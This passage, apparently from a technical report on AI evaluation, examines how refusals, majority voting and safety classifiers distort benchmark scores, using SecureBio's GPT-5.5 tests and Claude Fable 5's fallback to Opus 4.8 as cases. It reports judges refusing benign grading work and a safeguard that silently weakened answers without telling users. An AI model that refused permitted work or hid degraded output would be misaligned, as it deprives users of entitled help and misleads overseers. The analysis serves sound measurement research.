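| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

On average, 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The figures in the last column range from 18% to 28%. They are higher partly because they mix temperatures and partly because 20 runs give a label more chances to change than five, so they overstate what an evaluator would see in five runs at one temperature. Larger models may behave differently.

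Many of the changes were between neighbouring labels. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. In an exploratory breakdown by type of request, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same label), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

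Larsen also reports that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the multi-run label 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at 1.0. The study treats the multi-run label, which is the most common label, as the ground truth and concludes that a single run misclassifies about 7.5% of requests. But a run drawn at random from the 20 runs matches the most common label exactly as often as that label occurs, so the 92.5% is the average share of runs with that label. It measures how concentrated the labels are and doesn't show whether the most common label describes the model's behaviour well.

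In one of the study's examples, the model was asked for harmful instructions and refused 3 times, complied partially 9 times and complied fully 8 times. The "true" label is partial compliance, so the 8 fully compliant responses count as departures from it, although a safety evaluator would probably care about them most.

The same assumption weakens the study's advice to use at least three runs, which is based on agreement reaching 95%. Three runs usually give the same result as a larger vote, but a model that complies with a request in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of not complying in any of the three.

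### Voting on the judge's verdicts

Some of the label changes came from the judge. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, like the grader in Tamba's study. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 requests, and the judge was inconsistent on one. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with a label change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop doesn't measure judge noise alone, because borderline responses are the hardest to label and also the most likely sign that a model really is inconsistent.

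Majority voting is a good way to reduce judge noise if the votes are repeated verdicts on the same response. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a safe response 10% of the time, with independent errors. Over five safe responses, it will flag at least one 41% of the time. If it grades each response three times and the majority verdict is used, the error per response drops to 2.8%, and the chance of at least one false alarm over the five drops to 13%. This removes much of the judge's noise while still counting a harmful response when the other four are safe. A vote across the five responses would remove that harmful response along with the noise. Repeated verdicts also work for a model-based parser that sometimes misreads an answer.

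How much a majority vote helps depends on the judge. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged how persuasive replies to online posts were, and each model judged every reply three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times in 89.8% of cases, but MiniMax-M2.5 in only 58.5%. When verdicts are scores, they can be averaged instead. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial agents, runs its judge five times on each attempt and reports the mean.

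### Opinions with no correct answer

Researchers also give models questionnaires on politics and values. These items have no answer key, so the spread of answers is part of the result. If a model supports a tax rise in 55% of runs and opposes it in 45%, a majority vote records support, just as it would for a model that supports the rise every time. With only five runs, the recorded position is also unreliable, because the vote would record opposition about 41% of the time. On a questionnaire of 20 such items that all lean the same way, averaging the answers would place the model near the middle, while a majority vote on each item, over enough runs, would place it at the extreme.

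Models' answers to a repeated question range from nearly fixed to evenly split. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked 20 opinion questions 50 times for each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona, all 50 answers were the same, so a majority vote would lose no information. Answers varied more in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which asked moral questions about healthcare. Across 19 model configurations, the most common answer appeared in a median of 63% to 84% of ten runs, depending on the question.

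In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) recorded each model's most common stance on an issue and the share of answers that took it. They asked the models about contested issues in six neutral wordings, 15 times each. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took one side. But Claude 3.5 Haiku split 50–50 on whether to take down historic statues, so any single label for its stance would be arbitrary.

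Two studies from 2026 show how much results can change when a single answer replaces the distribution. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their greedy answers with sampled ones. The measure was the mean squared difference from people's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its difference from Americans was 0.188 with greedy decoding, well above the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. With sampling, the difference fell to 0.022, which is within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between Western countries.

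This is indirect evidence about voting, because a greedy answer isn't always the most common sampled answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) made the comparison directly and found much smaller effects. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predicted how survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections, five times per respondent. One method took the majority prediction as the respondent's vote, and the other used the share of runs that predicted a Democratic vote. With the majority method, an increase from one Democratic prediction to two has no effect, but an increase from two to three switches the whole vote to Democratic.

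Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and the two methods differed by at most 1.5 points for any demographic group. For Llama, whose predictions varied for 10% to 16% of respondents, the largest group error changed by at most 1.4 points. Both methods preserved the models' consistent errors. Claude, for example, underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections.

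Qi and colleagues had a sensible reason to use a majority vote, since each simulated voter can cast only one ballot. A study of a model's own opinions can instead report the share of samples that gave each answer. These shares may be quite stable even when individual answers aren't. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model was asked twice to recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents. The two recommendations matched for 85% of respondents, but the overall distribution across parties was practically identical both times.

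Libovický found that the difference from the human average settled after about 100 samples and that comparing whole distributions took several hundred, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten. More samples can't make the answers honest, though. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) found that nine models' scores on a standard personality questionnaire shifted strongly towards socially desirable traits when they were instructed to make a good impression. Asking the models to choose between two equally desirable statements reduced the shift substantially.

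Refusals also complicate a vote on opinions. Without any supporting arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 75 of its 90 responses (83.3%) in Triedman and Shmatikov's tests. A plurality vote over all the responses would return "refusal". If the evaluator dropped the refusals first, the other 15 responses would decide the model's recorded position.

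## What does leaving out refusals do to a score?

On a test with correct answers, a score without refusals covers only the items the model answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest. When two models refuse different items, their scores cover different sets of items, and the model with the higher score can do worse on the items that both answered.

### Two scores and a range

Suppose a model gives $N$ responses, of which $R$ are refusals and $C$ are correct. The answered-only score leaves the refusals out of the denominator, and the all-items score keeps them in:

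$$\text{Answered-only score}=\frac{C}{N-R}\qquad\qquad\text{All-items score}=\frac{C}{N}$$

The all-items score equals the answered-only score multiplied by the share of items answered. A model with an answered-only score of 80% has an all-items score of 72% if it refuses 10% of the items, and 48% if it refuses 40%.

Evaluators often want to know something else, namely what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. That depends on $a$, the share of the refused items that it would have got right:

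$$\frac{C+aR}{N}$$

The all-items score is the result when $a$ is 0. The answered-only score is the result when $a=C/(N-R)$, which means that the model would have done exactly as well on the refused items as on the others. Either could be a poor guess. Without further information, all we know is that $a$ lies between 0 and 1, so the full score lies between

$$\frac{C}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C+R}{N}.$$

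The distance between these worst-case bounds is the refusal rate, $R/N$. A 2% refusal rate hardly matters, but a 40% rate leaves 40 points of uncertainty. More runs narrow a confidence interval but not these bounds if the model keeps refusing the same items. An evaluator can sometimes narrow the bounds with an assumption. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, a model that guessed would get about a quarter of the refused items right, so $a$ is probably not much below 0.25.

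### Why the items are missing

Statisticians would treat refused items as missing data, and the remedies depend on why the items are missing. If refusals are unrelated to the items, as when a faulty connection cuts off one request in ten, the answered items are a random sample of the test, so the score on them is a fair estimate of the full score.

"Missing at random" is a weaker condition. Refusals may depend on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic, but within a topic they must be unrelated to whether the model would have been right. Suppose a test has 60 history items and 40 biology items. The model answers all the history items and gets 54 right. It refuses 30 of the biology items, regardless of their difficulty, and gets 5 of the other 10 right. Its answered-only score is 59 out of 70, or 84%, because history makes up 60 of the 70 answered items. Weighting each topic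 by its original share of the test gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%.

This correction needs a reasonable number of answered items in every topic, so it fails when a safeguard blocks a whole subject. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Data are missing not at random when refusals depend on what the result would have been, even among items that look alike in the evaluator's records. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure produces this pattern. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) gave several models short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, without web access. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 33% of the history questions and 81% of the music questions, while Claude Opus 4 refused 33% and 62%. Music and entertainment were the hardest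 topics for nearly all the models. On the music questions they answered, Opus was right 50% of the time and Sonnet 25%. Many of the refusals were abstentions in which the model replied that it didn't know.

Weighting by topic would correct for the shortage of music answers, but not for a tendency to skip the harder music questions. The answered questions alone can't show how strong that tendency is.

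Safety refusals depend on a question's topic, so they can remove easy items too. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that 215 of Claude Fable 5's 258 misses on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, were on questions that three other models all got right. If a model refuses mostly easy items, its score on the questions it answered understates what it would have scored if it had answered the whole test.

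Sometimes an evaluator can estimate $a$ directly by insisting on an answer. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, the researchers removed the images from some questions, and models from the GPT-5 family then declined to answer a small fraction of them. Making the models guess confirmed that they had been uncertain. This works for abstentions, but a model that refuses for safety reasons will probably refuse again when pressed.

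### A reversal over 100 items

Model A answers all 100 items on a test and gets 70 right. Model B refuses 40 hard items and gets 48 of the other 60 right.

| | 60 items that B answered | 40 items that B refused | Answered-only score | All-items score | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 51 right (85%) | 19 right (47.5%) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 48 right (80%) | No answers | 80% | 48% | 48% to 88% |

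B's answered-only score is 10 points higher than A's, but A did better on the 60 items that both models answered. B leads only because A's score includes 40 hard items that B refused to answer.

The all-items scores put A ahead by 22 points, which exaggerates the difference in ability in the other direction. B's bounds run from well below A's score to well above it, so they don't show which model could answer more items correctly. To tie with A, B would have needed to get 22 of the 40 refused items right, and A got only 19 of them. That is possible, but B would have had to beat A on the hard items despite trailing on the easier ones.

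Comparing the models only on the items that both answered (the common subset) removes the unfairness. A then leads by three items out of 60, which is too small a lead to rule out chance. Even if the models' results differed only on those three items, one of two equally good models would win all three a quarter of the time.

A common subset has two drawbacks. The model with the most refusals largely determines which items are in it, so the comparison covers only items that this model answers. The subset also shrinks as evaluators add models. If 15 models each refused a random tenth of the items, independently of one another, only about 21% of the test would remain.

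Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) had this problem in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, when they gave 15 models nine published persuasion tests. In one test, the model plays a con artist who asks another model for donations. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt, and once the researchers excluded refused and unreadable attempts, none of the 250 attempts had a score from all 15 models. In a debate test where the model argues for a wrong answer, the same exclusions cut the number of shared items from 185 to 77. The test's reliability, measured by how well rankings from two halves of the items agreed, fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

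### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, published results that show a reversal of this kind. In April 2026 it assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests of expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 refused at most 4.9% of the items, while the few models that scored higher on the items they answered refused many more. The last column below applies the formulas above to SecureBio's published figures.

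| Test and GPT-5.5's score | Model with a higher answered-only score | Share refused | All-items score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 64.7% | GPT-5.4 | 35% | At most 65% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 64.7% | Claude Opus 4 | More than 90% | Below 10% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 | More than half | Below 50% |
| World Class Bio, 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%) | About 16% | About 53% |
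| World Class Bio, 53.2% | GPT-5.4 (57.2%) | About 16% | About 48% |
| World Class Bio, 53.2% | GPT-5.2 (56.2%) | About 16% | About 47% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 would have to be right on practically every item it answered to match GPT-5.5's score across all items. GPT-5.5 therefore almost certainly ranks first among these models on the first two tests when refusals count as failures. On World Class Bio, it passes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 and is roughly level with GPT-5.2 Pro, whose score has a margin of error of 3.8 points.

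SecureBio had a good reason to focus on the answered items, because it wanted to know how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and a refusal doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. But Opus 4's result on the pathogen test comes from less than a tenth of the items, so its lowest and highest possible scores on the whole test are more than 90 points apart. SecureBio warns readers about this in its charts, where models that refused more than 25% of a test appear as faded points and a warning sign marks any that refused more than 90%.

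#### Refusals that earn marks

The formulas assume that a refusal contains nothing worth marking. SecureBio found this to be false in its tests of multi-step work. On one task, GPT-5.5 refused at least partly in 23% of attempts, but in those attempts it still typically submitted a partly correct answer. In a series of nine protein-design tasks, it sometimes announced a refusal and offered a safer alternative, and its work on that alternative met some of the original marking criteria. On one of the nine tasks, the model earned marks even though every attempt contained a refusal statement.

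Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, and all ten responses contain a refusal statement, but four also contain a correct answer. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 0%. If the evaluator removes refusals, the answered-only score is undefined because no responses remain. If the evaluator ignores the refusal statements and grades the answers, the score is 40%.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for the protein-design tasks drop every attempt with a refusal statement, including those that earned marks. The rule is consistent, but attempts that earned marks despite a refusal statement are the evidence that matters most to someone worried about misuse. Classifying responses by what they delivered, as Li and colleagues do, would keep that evidence. The evaluator should then record refusals and marks separately, because counting a response in both $C$ and $R$ would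 make the upper bound, $(C+R)/N$, too high.

### When the judge refuses

Judge models can also refuse. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. In one task, judges were asked to pick which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 such requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

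Sonnet also gave 168 replies that the scorer couldn't read, or 22.4% of the 751 requests it attempted. Software that counted refusals as unreadable replies would report that Sonnet failed to follow the answer format 41.7% of the time. The distinction matters because a clearer prompt might fix the formatting but wouldn't necessarily stop the judge from refusing to read medical passages.

In their consistency score, Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, because the judge did complete a response, but exclude a pair if the judge refused, because it gave no verdict. Treating "refusal" as a verdict of its own would be worse, because a judge that refused every request would appear perfectly consistent.

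Leaving out refused pairs means that each judge is scored on a different set of items. To check whether this mattered, the researchers compared the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. On those items, the estimated effect of rewording changed by less than one percentage point for each judge, so the differences between the judges didn't come from the choice of items. The check can't show how Sonnet would have judged the pairs it refused. Its consistency between wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%, because 130 of the 500 pairs are unresolved.

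Changing the wording can also affect whether a judge answers at all. When it does, dropping the refusals removes part of the effect the researchers set out to measure.

In an ordinary evaluation, a judge model's refusals can remove another model's answers from the score. Suppose a model answers every question on a medical test, but the judge refuses to grade a quarter of the answers. The published score covers only three quarters of the test, even though the model's own refusal rate is zero. The missing quarter is likely to include the most sensitive questions.

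### Filtering before or after a vote

When an evaluator also takes a majority vote, the result depends on which step comes first. Take an item with five runs, of which three are refusals and two are correct:

- If the evaluator removes the refusals and then votes, the correct answer wins by two votes to none, and the item counts as correct.
- If the evaluator votes first, "refusal" wins by three votes to two, and filtering then drops the item from the score.
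- If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, there are three failures against two successes, and the item counts as incorrect.

The effect on a whole test can be enormous. Imagine a model that refuses 60% of the time on every item and is always right when it answers. With five runs per item, its expected results are:

| Procedure | Share of items scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then vote | 92% | 100% |
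| Vote, then filter | 32% | 100% |
| Count refusals as failures, then vote | 100% | 32% |
| Count refusals as failures, then average | 100% | 40% |

A user who asks once gets a correct answer 40% of the time, and only the last row reports that figure. The first two procedures both give 100%, so a reader can't tell them apart without knowing how many items each one scored.

Removing refusals before voting also makes the vote less reliable. If the model refuses an item four times and answers it once, that one answer decides what is still counted as a "majority of five". The items the model refuses most therefore lose the reliability that voting was meant to add.

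Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of filtering before voting in *Aviary*, a paper on training AI agents to do scientific tasks. They ran an agent repeatedly on each multiple-choice question (32 times in their main results), removed runs in which it chose "unsure" or stopped without submitting an answer, and took the most common answer from the rest. Removing these abstentions and technical failures changes the calculation in the same way as removing safety refusals would. Voting raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both tests they tried, one on DNA sequences and one on scientific papers.

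Filtering out unsure runs may have produced some of that gain. Suppose an agent is correct in 40% of its runs on a question, unsure in 50% and wrong in 10%. If an unsure run counts as a failure, the single-run score is 40%. A vote over many runs almost always returns the correct answer if the unsure runs are removed, but usually returns "unsure" if they are included. Filtering before the vote is reasonable for a system that can retry until it has an answer. The voted score then describes that system, and the discarded runs count toward its running cost.

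One safeguard is to require a minimum number of valid runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, tests whether its results change when it excludes scenarios with fewer than five. Its main analysis leaves out refusals, and a second analysis replaces each refusal with the most common answer to that item. Comparing the two shows whether the conclusions depend on leaving out refusals, but the replacement assumes that the model would have given its usual answer, which may make its answers look more uniform than they are.

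Requiring a minimum number of valid answers can also turn a few refusals into a large loss of data. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) ran a personality questionnaire 15 times on a Llama model and collected 1,500 answers, of which 37 were refusals. It calculated a trait score only if at least 14 of the trait's 16 items had valid answers, and kept a run's personality profile only if every trait met that minimum. This removed five of the 15 profiles, although only 2.5% of the answers were refusals. Requiring complete answers could have removed far more, because if refusals at that rate fell at random, only about 8% of 100-question runs would have none.

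### Knowledge, service or safeguards off

Evaluators who disagree about refusals are often measuring different things. Some measure what a model can do and filter out refusals, because a model may refuse a task it could complete. Others measure what users receive and count refusals as failures. A third approach is to switch off the safeguards so that the model rarely refuses.

#### Filtering to measure ability

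Dementaviciute and colleagues give good evidence that a model can score low on a task it is able to do well. In one of their tests, a model had to persuade another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but it corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The models that declined most often had the lowest overall scores but appeared the most persuasive when they tried.

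Even so, those successes may overstate the models' ability. A model that argues for only some of the false claims may pick the most believable ones, which would raise its success rate. Filtering also leaves nothing to score when a model refuses everything. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword, so it dropped out of that ranking. Someone who saw only the filtered table might not realise that one of the most capable models was missing.

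The choice of rule affected the study's main result, how well the tests agreed on the order of the models. The researchers measured this with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation was 0.25 with refusals scored as zero and 0.34 with refusals left out. Scoring refusals as zero lowered the agreement by about a quarter, but most of the disagreement between the tests had other causes. Five of the seven academic studies that the tests came from don't mention refusals, so their readers can't tell which rule produced the scores.

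#### Counting refusals to measure service

Most refusals are useless to someone who needs an answer, however much the model knows. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so their answered-only scores were similar. But o3 gave more correct answers overall because it rarely refused, and that difference would matter to a customer choosing between these models for a question-answering service.

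A fixed denominator, which counts every item, also prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions. Similarly, researchers running clinical trials usually analyse patients in their assigned groups, even if some stopped taking the drug, because those who stop may differ from those who continue.

The weakness of the all-items score is that it gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same mark. A model with 48 correct answers and 52 refusals scores the same as one with 48 correct answers and 52 confident errors, though most users would prefer the first for medical or legal questions. OpenAI treats a refusal as better than an inaccurate answer when the model is uncertain, and it reports correct, incorrect and refused responses separately. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the all-items score can also be falsely reassuring, because it falls when a developer adds a filter even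 if the model's knowledge is unchanged.

#### Switching safeguards off

Removing a model's safeguards gets closer to measuring its ability, because evaluators can score the answers that would otherwise be missing instead of making assumptions about them. Safeguards can also be removed only in part. For SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned off the filter that blocks biological requests before they reach the model, but did not remove the model's own trained tendency to refuse. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the rest.

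For the next model, SecureBio also had access to a "railfree" version, which has no external filters and no trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that the version intended for launch refused outright, but on which the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The launch version would have had an all-items score of zero and no answered-only score, so neither scoring method would have measured what the underlying model could do.

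The score of a railfree model (one without guardrails) is the best evidence for a claim about dangerous ability, but few evaluators can get it because only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model. People also use the launch version, not the railfree one, and the training that separates the two could affect more than refusals. A report should therefore give the railfree score alongside the launch version's score, as SecureBio's does.

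Models being compared should also be tested with the same safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's figure included blocks by its safety filters, while GPT-5.5's filters were off, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about which model would refuse more reliably in public use.

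## How did the treatment of refusals change the scores of Claude Fable 5?

The way refusals were scored changed Claude Fable 5's results by tens of points on some science and security tests and hardly at all on many others. On one science test, its score was 93% or 56%, depending on whether a second model's answers counted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed the filter in front of it several times over the summer, so its scores could change even though the model stayed the same.

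### What happened to a blocked request

Fable 5 is one of two products that run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (learned parameters). Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and only a small group of vetted partners can use it. The safeguards are classifiers, automated systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, or attempts to copy the model. When a classifier triggers, the result depends on how the user reached Fable 5:

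- In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.
- In the API, the user gets a refusal with a reason, and no other model answers unless the developer has enabled a fallback.
- In some other interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically, users can't switch this off, and the software logs an event each time.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

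The score could also depend on which service was used to access the model. UK AISI's Inspect software can enable the fallback and record which model produced each response, but only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, it ignores the option and prints a warning. The same code could therefore produce a score that includes Opus 4.8's answers on one service but many refusals on another.

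One safeguard was even harder to account for, because evaluators can count refusals and fallbacks, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like any other poor answer. At launch, Anthropic weakened the model as it ran when users made requests about frontier AI development, and Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that users got no notice. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback.

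### GPQA Diamond under two rules

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that the API had refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. It also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives both sets:

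| Rule | GPQA Diamond | Rank on GPQA Diamond | Vals Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's answers count | 93.18% | 2nd | 75.14% |
| Refusals count as failures | 55.56% | 94th | 74.92% |

Suppose the filter blocks a share $f$ of the items. Fable 5 gets a share $A$ of the remaining items right, and the fallback gets a share $B$ of the blocked items right. The two scores are then

$$\text{Blended score}=(1-f)A+fB\qquad\qquad\text{Refusals as failures}=(1-f)A$$

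The difference, $fB$, is the share of the test that Opus 4.8 got right in Fable 5's place. On GPQA Diamond, this is 37.6%, or about 75 of the 198 questions. If both models were right about 93% of the time, the filter blocked about 40% of the test.

Anthropic reports a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the filter, so the underlying model could almost certainly have answered most of the blocked questions. The fall to 55.56% therefore measures the filter's effect and is almost no evidence of how much science the model knows.

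That lower score is still the right one for a developer who plans to send science questions through the API without a fallback, because it measures how often Fable 5 itself answers correctly. A developer who saw only the 93% would expect more correct answers than they would get.

Refusals can also count as failures even when nobody chose that rule. MemClaw (2026), a software vendor, had judge models score 80 of Fable 5's answers, four of which were blank, apparently because of safety refusals. Three judges gave each blank answer about 1 out of 10. Without those 12 scores, Fable 5's average would have risen to about 8.8, putting it in first place, ahead of GPT-5.6. But that average leaves out four questions that its competitors still had to answer.

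#### Why the overall index barely moved

Counting refusals as failures lowered Claude Fable 5's Vals Index score by only 0.22 points, while its GPQA Diamond score fell by 37.62 points. This rule cannot raise a score on any test, so gains on other tests could not have offset the GPQA Diamond fall. GPQA Diamond can therefore have a weight of at most 0.6% (0.22/37.62) in the index, and it is almost certainly not included.

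Including it would have made the problem more visible, but averaging would still have diluted the effect. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, a 37.6-point fall on one test lowers the total by 3.8 points. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 5 points on the Vals Index, so a large fall in one field could look like an ordinary difference between two models.

The index measures average performance on a particular mix of work, so it can reasonably leave out GPQA Diamond. A company whose work resembles that mix can use the index, but a biology laboratory needs the scores on biology tests, with the refusal rate for each.

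### Scores that include the fallback's answers

Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, used blended scores for its launch results. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another developer. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use.

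A blended score best describes what people get in Anthropic's apps, where the fallback is automatic. It also suits a developer who will enable the fallback and cares only whether the task gets done. It is a less certain measure of Fable 5 alone, even when the fallback rate is low. Fable 5's blended score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53%, so its own correct answers made up between 44% and 53% of the test. Opus 4.8, the runner-up, scored just under 46%. Fable 5 would probably have kept first place without the fallback, since Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have answered nearly all the blocked questions correctly, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

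#### How Anthropic reported its own results

Anthropic's system card also uses blended scores for Fable 5, and it gives scores for Mythos 5 on many of the same kinds of test. When both models have a score on the same benchmark, the difference shows how much the filter lowers Fable 5's result. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software engineering problems, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

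In 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, a classifier blocked the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. With Opus 4.8's results on those trials included, Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 (83.4%) and Opus 4.8 working alone (82.7%). If those trials had counted as failures, Fable 5 would have scored between 63.4% and 79.1%, below both.

The blended score was also 2.6 points lower than the 86.9% expected from applying Mythos 5's average to the unblocked share of trials and Opus 4.8's average to the rest. The difference could be due to chance. The blocked tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a partly completed task.

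Only four benchmarks in the system card's summary table have scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version. GPQA Diamond has a score only for Mythos 5, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5 would refuse a large part of the test. The two names were also easy to mix up. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

#### Separating the two models' tasks

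The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* describes the benchmark as long professional tasks from 55 industries, with 147 of them public. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
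| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

This method comes closest to measuring Fable 5's own ability on work that the filter permits. The other models' results appear to cover the same tasks. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on those tasks as on the whole test, which suggests that the filter didn't leave Fable 5 with unusually easy tasks.

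The ranking of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 remains uncertain because a two-point gap on 147 tasks is about three tasks. The article says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% average to 22.0% only if Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of tasks. The 35% and 15% may count different things, such as any refusal during a task and a lasting change of model.

### ProgramBench and other missing scores

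*ProgramBench* gives a model a finished program and its documentation, and the model must write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's classifiers treated this as a cybersecurity task and blocked it for Fable 5. The company's system card reports ranges of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, and explains why Fable 5 has no separate score. This explanation is more informative than a score of zero, which readers could mistake for an inability to program, or a blended score, which would mostly or entirely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

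Machine Heart reports that Fable 5 refused all 200 ProgramBench tasks and scored zero, but ranked first on the leaderboard. One ordinary scoring rule can't produce both results. One possible explanation is that the leaderboard counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so if those answers counted, Opus 4.8 would have earned the whole score under Fable 5's name. The first-place ranking is unconfirmed without an account from ProgramBench's own team. The blocking is well supported because Anthropic also describes it.

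A test's subject does not reliably show how much of the test the filter will block, so an evaluator has to measure the refusal rate on each test. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing security vulnerabilities and found no refusals.

Claude Fable 5 is missing a verified score on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning for a reason unrelated to refusals. The foundation declined to run the evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions.

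### When the filter changed and the model didn't

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after the launch and re-released it in July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that benchmarks models on professional work, had tested it in June and tested it again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the following scores:

| Test | June | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
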